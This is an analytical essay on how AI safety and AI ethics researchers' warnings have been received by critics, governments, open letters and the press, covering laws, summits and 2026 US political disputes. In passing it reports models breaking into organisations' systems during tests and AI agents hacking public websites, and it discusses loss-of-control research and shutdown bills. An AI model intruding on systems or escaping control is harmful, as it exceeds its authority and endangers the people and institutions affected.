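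Critics can make a strong case without accusing anyone of lying if they show that the companies lose little by issuing these warnings, gain investment and influence from them, and would probably continue issuing them whether or not the danger was real. An outsider would then have little reason to treat the warnings as evidence of danger.

### Scott Alexander's reply

The best-known defence is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) by Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger close to the AI safety community. Alexander calls all three accusations "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

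He bases the first point on a survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority. Grace's team collected the answers in 2024, before the alarming events of 2026.

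Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had criticised the previous round, held in 2023, arguing that the framing of the question itself promoted the idea of an apocalypse. The share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance did vary with the wording, from 38% to 51%, but even 38% is far too many to come from a handful of executives. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which concedes that a terse account of the 2022 survey may have caused some misunderstandings.

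Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer the survey, and people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. Academics read what companies publish, so their fears aren't fully independent. The survey's overall percentage doesn't support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because it doesn't compare the two groups. But the survey does show that many people with no AI company to promote share the concern, which seriously weakens the claim that the industry invented it.

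Bengio is a good example for Alexander to use, because he is an academic who did not work for a major AI company. Alexander says the same of Hinton, but Hinton spent a decade at Google. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. People who suspect that money explains the warnings should be equally suspicious of reassurance from someone with money at stake.

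Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei talked with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. Amodei did not yet work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he said in a podcast interview that he mainly worked on safety and hoped competing organisations would cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

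Amodei can't have been advertising a company he founded eight years later. Some of the industry's harshest critics agree that the beliefs came first. The philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety before turning against it, told Hendrix that the profit motive is at most half the explanation for companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Torres's account, their founders wanted to build superintelligence because they believed it would bring either utopia or extinction. Torres considers these ideas dangerous partly because the founders sincerely hold them, which contradicts the view that the warnings are only a sales pitch.

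Alexander's third point is the least certain. Warnings can frighten customers and encourage governments to impose expensive rules, so a company that used them purely as marketing would be taking a large risk. But companies sometimes take such risks, and AI companies have raised enormous sums despite their warnings.

The AI industry also funds both sides of the debate over regulation, which fits badly with the idea of a single plan for regulatory capture. According to bradleclerc, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation, while investors including Andreessen Horowitz backed a rival group that wanted to raise $125 million to oppose regulation. California's SB 53 places some duties only on large developers, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to drive out small ones. Still, a company can lobby for a sensible law and also try to make its own practices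 the legal standard. In a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe*, the safety researcher Richard Ngo complained that people who want regulation to prevent catastrophe had thought too little about how capture might defeat that purpose.

### Sincere warnings that serve a company

Even if Amodei is sincere, his warnings may still be good for business. Bristow and colleagues point out that corporations can profit from stories about powerful, uncontrollable AI "regardless of their truth status". If investors prefer founders who think AI will transform the world, people who have sincerely believed it since 2013 will end up running the largest companies.

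Economists call one version of this "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the bans removed their legal competition. In AI, the same person can have both moral and commercial motives. A chief executive may honestly believe that only careful companies should build advanced AI, and also that their own company is the careful one. Transformer describes how companies use this reasoning to justify going faster, arguing that because the technology is dangerous, good developers must build it before bad ones do.

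The sensible response is to judge the warning and the proposed remedy separately. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* accepts that AI could cause many kinds of catastrophe, and asks why private companies should have so much power over it. A reader can believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still reject the idea that Anthropic should be building AI. Rules that would heavily burden the speaker's own company deserve more trust than rules that would mainly burden its competitors, because people are more persuasive when they speak against their own interests.

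Alexander's historical evidence makes Amodei look honest, but it also means that his general warning contains little new information. Amodei believed in the danger before modern language models existed, so he would probably be giving the same warning today whatever Anthropic had found. Listeners learn more when he reports something he could not have known in 2013, such as Anthropic's models breaking into real organisations' systems during tests.

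## How governments have received each community

Governments often listen to a warning without acting on it. A minister can invite researchers to a summit and quote them in a speech without changing the law. Binding rules are harder to get, because companies lobby against them and someone has to enforce them, so they are a better measure of a community's standing than speeches. Institutes, appointments and voluntary pledges fall somewhere in between.

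Laws can be misleading evidence of a community's credibility, because a government may adopt an idea for reasons that have little to do with the researchers who promoted it. Europe, for example, had laws against discrimination long before there were conferences on algorithmic fairness. Appointments are better evidence of whether officials trust particular people.

### Ethics research enters policy

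In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The sociologist Alondra Nelson led the work, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had spent years studying unfair algorithms, helped write it. Under its five principles, automated systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination, protect people's data, provide notice and an explanation, and let people reach a human being. Most of this would have been familiar to people who attended AI ethics conferences, but the Blueprint created no legal duties.

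In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to test any AI that affected people's rights and to check it for discrimination. An agency that could not meet the requirements by December had to stop using the system unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. The rules applied only to the government's own use of AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, hired three critics of the industry as advisers in late 2021, under its chair, Lina Khan. They were Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, and the latter two went on to run the AI Now Institute. In December 2023, after all three had left, the commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It alleged that the software had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in areas with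 many Black or Asian residents. Gebru had helped document similar errors in 2018. Nobody has shown that the advisers or the research caused the case, but the commission had clearly accepted the argument that a biased system can be an unfair business practice under existing law.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them. The Act also bans some practices, including most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

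The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared, and required makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The rules began to apply in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The rules closest to the safety community's concerns therefore took effect sooner, even though the ethics community's concerns fill more of the Act.

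A binding rule can also achieve very little. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for racial and sex bias. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

### From Bletchley to the first safety institutes

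The safety community gained influence with governments faster. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The next month he put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge of a new £100 million taskforce. Hogarth had recently written a newspaper essay urging governments to slow the race to "God-like AI", so the government knew his views when it appointed him.

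In November 2023 Sunak held a summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain turned its taskforce into the first AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own that week. In April 2024 the American institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had publicly estimated a substantial chance of an AI catastrophe.

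The ethics community had a smaller role at Bletchley. More than 100 trade unions, charities and individuals signed a letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the people AI affected most. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, took up their argument in a speech in London that week. She described an elderly man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

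The Bletchley declaration had no enforcement, and the 16 companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish plans for handling severe risks did so voluntarily. Britain's Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful models after its election in July 2024, but introduced no bill in its first year. President Biden's October 2023 order did require developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but it rested on presidential authority, so the next president could revoke it by signing another order.

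### California's two bills

In 2024 the safety community tried to get a law passed in California. The state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if their failures led to a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses of the legislature passed it.

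Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. An ethics researcher might have made the first point, since it supports regulating how people use a system rather than the system itself. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, many about harms such as deepfakes. Most placed far lighter requirements on big developers than SB 1047 did, so his decisions do not show that he simply trusted one community more.

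After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill. Wiener used the group's report in drafting SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto. The new act dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the special liability for catastrophes. It kept the requirement to publish safety plans and added a duty to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Its full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue.

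The safety community won a binding law, SB 53, by asking for less. The law mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risks and lets them decide how much to do.

### The reversal of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the following month, Vice-President JD Vance told world leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and governments should be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules. Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries supported.

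Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

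In July 2025 Trump signed an order on "preventing woke AI", which required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. It called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a destructive ideology and criticized a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order accepted one of the ethics community's main findings, that a developer's choices can bias a model, but used it against efforts to make models treat groups more equally.

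In a less famous order that may have done more damage, Trump told agencies in April 2025 to stop enforcing "disparate impact" rules as far as the law allowed. Under these rules a practice can be illegal because of its results, even if nobody meant to discriminate. They matter for AI because a hiring program can rank women below equally qualified men without anyone intending it, and an applicant who must prove intent will usually lose. The government had now largely withdrawn from the kind of case that ethics research supports best, though private lawsuits could continue. In May a federal judge let older job applicants proceed together in a case against Workday, whose software screens candidates.

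### Why the ethics community lost more

The ethics community lost more support than the safety community in both the British and American governments. The British institute stopped working on bias but kept studying whether models could escape human control. On the day of the "woke AI" order, the White House published a plan to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from the government's guide to AI risk. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and understanding their internal workings, and for the renamed American institute to test advanced models for national security risks.

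The difference seems to come mainly from how easily each community could restate its concerns in terms the new governments liked. Safety researchers and generals both see a model that helps someone make a biological weapon as a problem. Research on bias used the same vocabulary as diversity programmes that Trump had campaigned against, so a hostile official could find it by searching for keywords. The American decisions followed an election, and no agency published new evidence that either community had been wrong.

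Party politics explains Britain's change less well, because the Labour government that renamed the institute had promised binding rules for powerful models seven months earlier. The government may have wanted investment and good relations with Washington, though its ministers said the change was about security.

The safety community also lost Biden's reporting requirement, its only binding federal rule on developers. Some protections the ethics community wanted survived under different names. In April 2025 Trump's budget office replaced Biden's instructions to agencies but still required testing, human oversight and an appeals process for "high-impact" AI.

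### The White House before September 2026

By the spring of 2026 American officials were arguing about advanced AI as a security problem, and in particular about Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. TechCentral.ie described a camp of "AI hawks" that included Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. They wanted tighter restrictions on such models because they feared rivals such as China would misuse them. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took a middle position and wanted companies to show new models to the government voluntarily. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI "czar", opposed even that. According to The Daily Beast, he reportedly persuaded Trump to shelve an order setting up voluntary reviews.

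Officials struggled to agree on what they could say in public. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said future AI systems might go through a process like the Food and Drug Administration's process for medicines. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that colleagues including Wiles quickly played this down.

The Trump administration nevertheless intervened more directly than Biden's had. In June it asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6 and forced Anthropic to suspend access to models including Fable 5. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Sacks warning that the country would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The safety community had long wanted governments to be able to stop a release. The administration now did so case by case, without accepting the community's reasons or writing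 a general rule.

Part of the explanation may be who delivered the warning. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles did not usually handle AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos might do to the financial system. One source called Bessent a "sober actor" whom banks and other operators of vital services trusted. Researchers who warn about extinction lack the credibility that a treasury secretary has in the White House when discussing banks.

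At the start of September the administration had finished a framework for reviewing some advanced models but had not published it. It was still debating whether to create a regulator like FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. At the same time, it was urging other countries not to set up new AI regulators. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, describes the Commerce Department and OSTP competing for control of the policy. A White House spokesperson called this "fake news". The evidence comes largely from anonymous officials, who may have spoken to the press to help their own side.

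### Trump's "hoax" posts and the administration's reasons

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, and his colleagues' messages of support, made this private argument public. Two days later, a reporter asked Trump whether he was worried about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*. He was instead concerned about losing to China, which he said was about a year behind.

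On 14 September Trump went much further, declaring in a series of posts that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). Salon quotes another post in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster". That day he also telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview in Los Angeles, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

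According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), the president's list of hoaxes includes AI risk, climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Putting AI risk on that list gave his supporters a reason to reject it without considering the evidence, because many already distrusted the people who had warned about the others.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". People are often more believable when they speak against their own interests, but Trump took it as a sign that something was wrong with the speakers.

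Sacks described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the elections and to competition from freely available models. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Coxon had planned his publicity, but that does not show that anyone else directed him. The Daily Beast points out that Sacks himself stands to benefit from policies he helps to influence.

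Sacks's more serious argument was that companies worried about the pace of AI should slow themselves down, without using the government to hold back their competitors (Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*). Anthropic later did slow down for six weeks. But a company that slows alone may only let a rival take the lead, which would not make the world safer. Altman wrote that the companies needed the government's help with international coordination, which no company can arrange by itself.

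The administration refused mainly because of competition with China. Trump wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, said that under a moratorium the United States would "lose our edge to China". A long one-sided halt could well have that effect. But if Trump's estimate of a one-year lead was right and China did not speed up, the United States would still be ahead after a delay of a few months.

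As further reasons, Trump said that AI and data centres would drive more economic growth than oil or the internet had, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. His officials had just used some of that power against OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports his second point but is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger was a hoax.

Some of Trump's officials seem to have disagreed with him. Three days after the posts, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails. Wiles, who had coordinated AI policy for eight months, later ceased to be chief of staff, which left what The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls a void.

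### Bipartisan calls for limits in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties took the warnings more seriously than Trump did. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Five proposals were under discussion in mid-September:

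| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators |
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; block state laws on AI development for three years |
| Federal testing programme | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks including loss of control |
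| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a human-operated off switch; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
| Reporting bill, not yet published | John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |

The safety community's ideas dominate the list. None of the five is mainly about discrimination, surveillance or labour.

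Coxon did not create this support, since Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill a year earlier. When they asked for a vote in September, they argued that AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Incidents persuade politicians partly because nobody has to trust the person who reports them. Some politicians also credited individuals. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

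Congress listened to advocates but did not vote on their proposals. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill had enough support to advance, and several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that passed. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, and some AI safety advocates disliked the Frontier Act for the same reason. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but thought industry should write the first rules.

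Johnson said he would call the House back to vote "if we had the solution", but its members left for a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had already concluded that the chance of action before the elections was essentially gone.

### The states, the EU and Asia

American states went ahead with their own AI laws despite federal efforts to block them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump tried again to block state laws that December, with an order that set up a team to sue states and put some of their broadband funding at risk. About a week later New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which resembles California's SB 53. SB 53 came into force in January 2026 as planned.

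State officials also used older laws. In September 2026 Florida's Republican attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI over its safety measures. On 14 October a group of state attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The first case drew on reports of models causing security incidents and the second concerns harm to present users, so OpenAI was by then facing legal action over both communities' concerns.

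Protections against biased algorithms have been harder to establish in the states. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

The European Commission responded to the September warnings by calling for global rules before a planned meeting between Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping. The call required little of the Commission, and its standing with the safety community rests more on the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine makers of general-purpose models, including the American companies, whatever the US government thinks of their warnings.

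China matters most to the American argument because Trump and Johnson both cite it as a reason not to regulate. Trump wrote on 14 September that Xi had just promised to do "absolutely nothing" to stand in the way of AI. On 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's position.

China's laws do not fit Trump's description. Rules in force since 2022 forbid companies from using algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices and require delivery platforms to protect their workers' rights when software assigns orders and sets working hours. Providers of public chatbots have had to take steps against discrimination since 2023 and must also follow the Communist Party's line on political content. Government guidance published in 2024 and 2025 discusses the possibility of people losing control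 of AI. China also signed the Bletchley declaration.

These rules show that the Chinese government accepts some of the same ideas. They are weaker evidence that it trusts independent researchers, because it allows little organised criticism and often has its own reasons for controlling technology companies. Rules about prices and chatbots also don't necessarily slow the development of more powerful models, so an American who fears losing the race can accept that China regulates AI and still worry.

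South Korea addressed both communities' concerns in one law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in areas such as hiring, lending and health care. It also requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to manage safety risks. The government promised at least a year without fines, so the law has hardly been tested.

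### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

The White House changed its tone at the end of September, though it did not withdraw the word "hoax". On 29 September AI companies signed a pledge with Trump to police themselves. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, notes that the pledge's rules were similar to what the companies were already doing. The day before, OpenAI had announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in safety tests. That decision supports Johnson's view that companies can restrain themselves, but OpenAI was withholding its own product, and the pledge gave nobody else the power to make it do so.

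Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which the White House presented as the start of a new era in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). In *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, Compton (2026) describes the new term as the government's preferred one for all official communications. The safety community had used "superintelligence" for possible future systems, but the order applied nearly the same word to software that agencies already had. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A broad definition could make a ban on superintelligence, such as the one Sanders and Casar want, sound like a ban on all AI.

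In early October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Within days, after accusing Anthropic of "fraudulent" use of government systems, the task force announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. California had passed a law a year earlier imposing a similar reporting duty, with deadlines and fines. The task force's requirement was broader as announced, but the task force has no power to pass a statute.

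One of its leaders was Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC. On 14 October his agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, each more than 50 pages long. The agency wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. It also planned to make executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the demands to growing public concern about advanced models. That concern may have affected when the subpoenas were sent, but it can't explain why the inquiry began, because Walker reports that it was under way before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July.

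Ferguson had recently accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. He could still investigate without trusting the people giving the warnings, because consumer protection law concerns whether a company treated people unfairly or misled them. The FTC had used the same law against Rite Aid in 2023. Candour now carries a legal risk for Anthropic and OpenAI, since a lawyer could compare an employee's statement that nobody knows how to make the technology safe with the company's advertisements.

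The government's own testers also came under closer political control. By November, the former AI Safety Institute, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This might get their findings to the president's advisers faster, but it would also give outsiders a reason to doubt any reassuring result the centre publishes, especially while the president calls the danger a hoax.

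## Open letters and news coverage

People who sign an open letter lend it their credibility. A reader who can't judge whether AI threatens humanity may still recognise a Turing Award winner's name, and a mixed list of scientists, executives and politicians suggests that more than one faction supports the claim. Between March 2023 and October 2025, the AI safety community published three well-known statements, and four AI ethics researchers publicly answered the first.

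### The pause letter of March 2023

In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against existential risks, asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month. FLI cited "extensive research" and the laboratories' own admissions of risk to support its request (letter reposted in Stein-Perlman, 2023, *FLI open letter*).

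Fortune (2023) opened its report on the letter calling for a pause in AI development with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, two of more than 1,100 early signatories. Bengio also signed, and the total later passed 30,000. Musk's name attracted readers but also gave them reason to be suspicious. He registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month, so he stood to gain if the leading companies paused for six months. His foundation had also given the Future of Life Institute (FLI) more than $4 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, and FLI had to start verifying new ones.

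Margaret Mitchell complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the affected models as "larger than GPT-4". This did little to clarify the threshold, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size and a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one.

No leading company paused. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected them to, and that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the organisers credited the letter with starting a global conversation. They pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These followed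 the letter, but so did Hinton's departure from Google, and the public was still getting used to ChatGPT, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed.

### The reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

FLI had cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper among its evidence. Three days after the letter became public, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They accused FLI of following longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the distant future, and of ignoring worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most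 affected, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants, to have a say.

These four researchers were few beside the 30,000 signatories, but FLI had used their research to support its case, and they had unusual authority to say that it did not. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* focused on their objection.

The four were less fair when they replied that FLI's letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms", including synthetic media, since they had just quoted its call for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. Their criticism of longtermism explains why FLI cares about extinction, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

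The EU's AI Act later required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which is close to one of the requests in the four researchers' reply. The reply may have had little influence on this requirement, since publishers and artists had wanted similar disclosure for copyright reasons.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to society such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers say in the same document that they wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the danger seriously. A worried scientist may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a public list of signatories shows that others are worried too.

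More than 350 people signed at first, according to Goudarzi (2023). They included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The signatories came from both the ethics and safety communities, and included Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of ethical AI research after Gebru's departure, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later studied the split between the two communities.

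The chief executives had not signed the pause letter. This statement was much easier for them to sign because it gave no date or probability and did not ask anyone to stop doing anything. The same lack of detail makes a broad statement hard to act on.

The organisers and the press presented the signatories differently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had a headline about "Top AI Scientists", while DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) put the executives first. Readers would associate scientists with expertise but might suspect executives of self-interest. The press release also described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a stronger claim than the signatories had made, because they had compared the priority the risks should have rather than their probability.

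Britain held its AI summit five months after the statement appeared, but the statement may not have prompted it, since Sunak had met the heads of the three leading companies before the statement came out. Ted Lieu, a congressman who signed in 2023, co-sponsored the "kill switch" bill in 2026. That is clearer evidence of the statement's influence, though he may have signed because he was already worried.

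### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

FLI's next major letter went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described them in its newsletter as a "bipartisan coalition". They included Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, as well as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. Many news reports led with the signatures of Prince Harry and Meghan.

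A duke's signature is little evidence of whether superintelligence is dangerous. Rice's and Bannon's signatures were more useful because the two rarely agree, and each could reach people who would ignore the other. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, and the only one of the three statements they endorsed required no action from them.

No government imposed a ban. Sanders and Casar proposed something similar in Congress the following year, but Trump called the danger a hoax, so Republicans remained divided despite Bannon's support. By then open letters had also become common, and each new one had to compete with the others for attention. In the summer of 2026 alone, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered one letter about freely available models and another about the pace of development, and OpenAI released a third about cyberdefence.

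### Whom reporters quote

News reports reach many more people than the letters themselves, and reporters choose which experts those people hear. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets in 2018. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Institute's later *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

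The imbalance looked larger in the *New York Times* six years later. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) analysed a sample of the newspaper's articles from January to March 2024. Commercial technology companies employed 67% of the people quoted, while only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The two studies are not directly comparable, since the first counted sources across several outlets and the second covered three months of one newspaper. Barakat does not give the number of articles in the sample. Some quotes from companies are also to be expected, because a report about a company will naturally quote it.

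Barakat also noticed that reporters tended to call people in industry "experts" without qualification, but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Academics and campaigners appeared less often, usually as sceptics.

However, we learn little about the two communities by sorting people by employer, because an Anthropic researcher who fears extinction and an Anthropic salesperson both count as industry. A high share of industry sources could help the safety community, many of whose members work in AI labs, and make it harder for independent ethics researchers to be heard.

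Past contact with reporters also matters. Before most of the letters appeared, researchers had counted Bengio's name nearly 500 times in 344 Canadian news articles, mainly as an authority on building AI. Reporters therefore already knew him as a source when he began to warn about AI.

Relying on industry sources seems to affect the tone of news coverage. Vicsek (2026) coded 208 articles from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, published in the year before the boom in generative AI. Articles were more positive when developers or vendors were the only sources. This does not prove that the sources caused the tone, because an editor who already wants a positive story about a product will probably choose industry sources.

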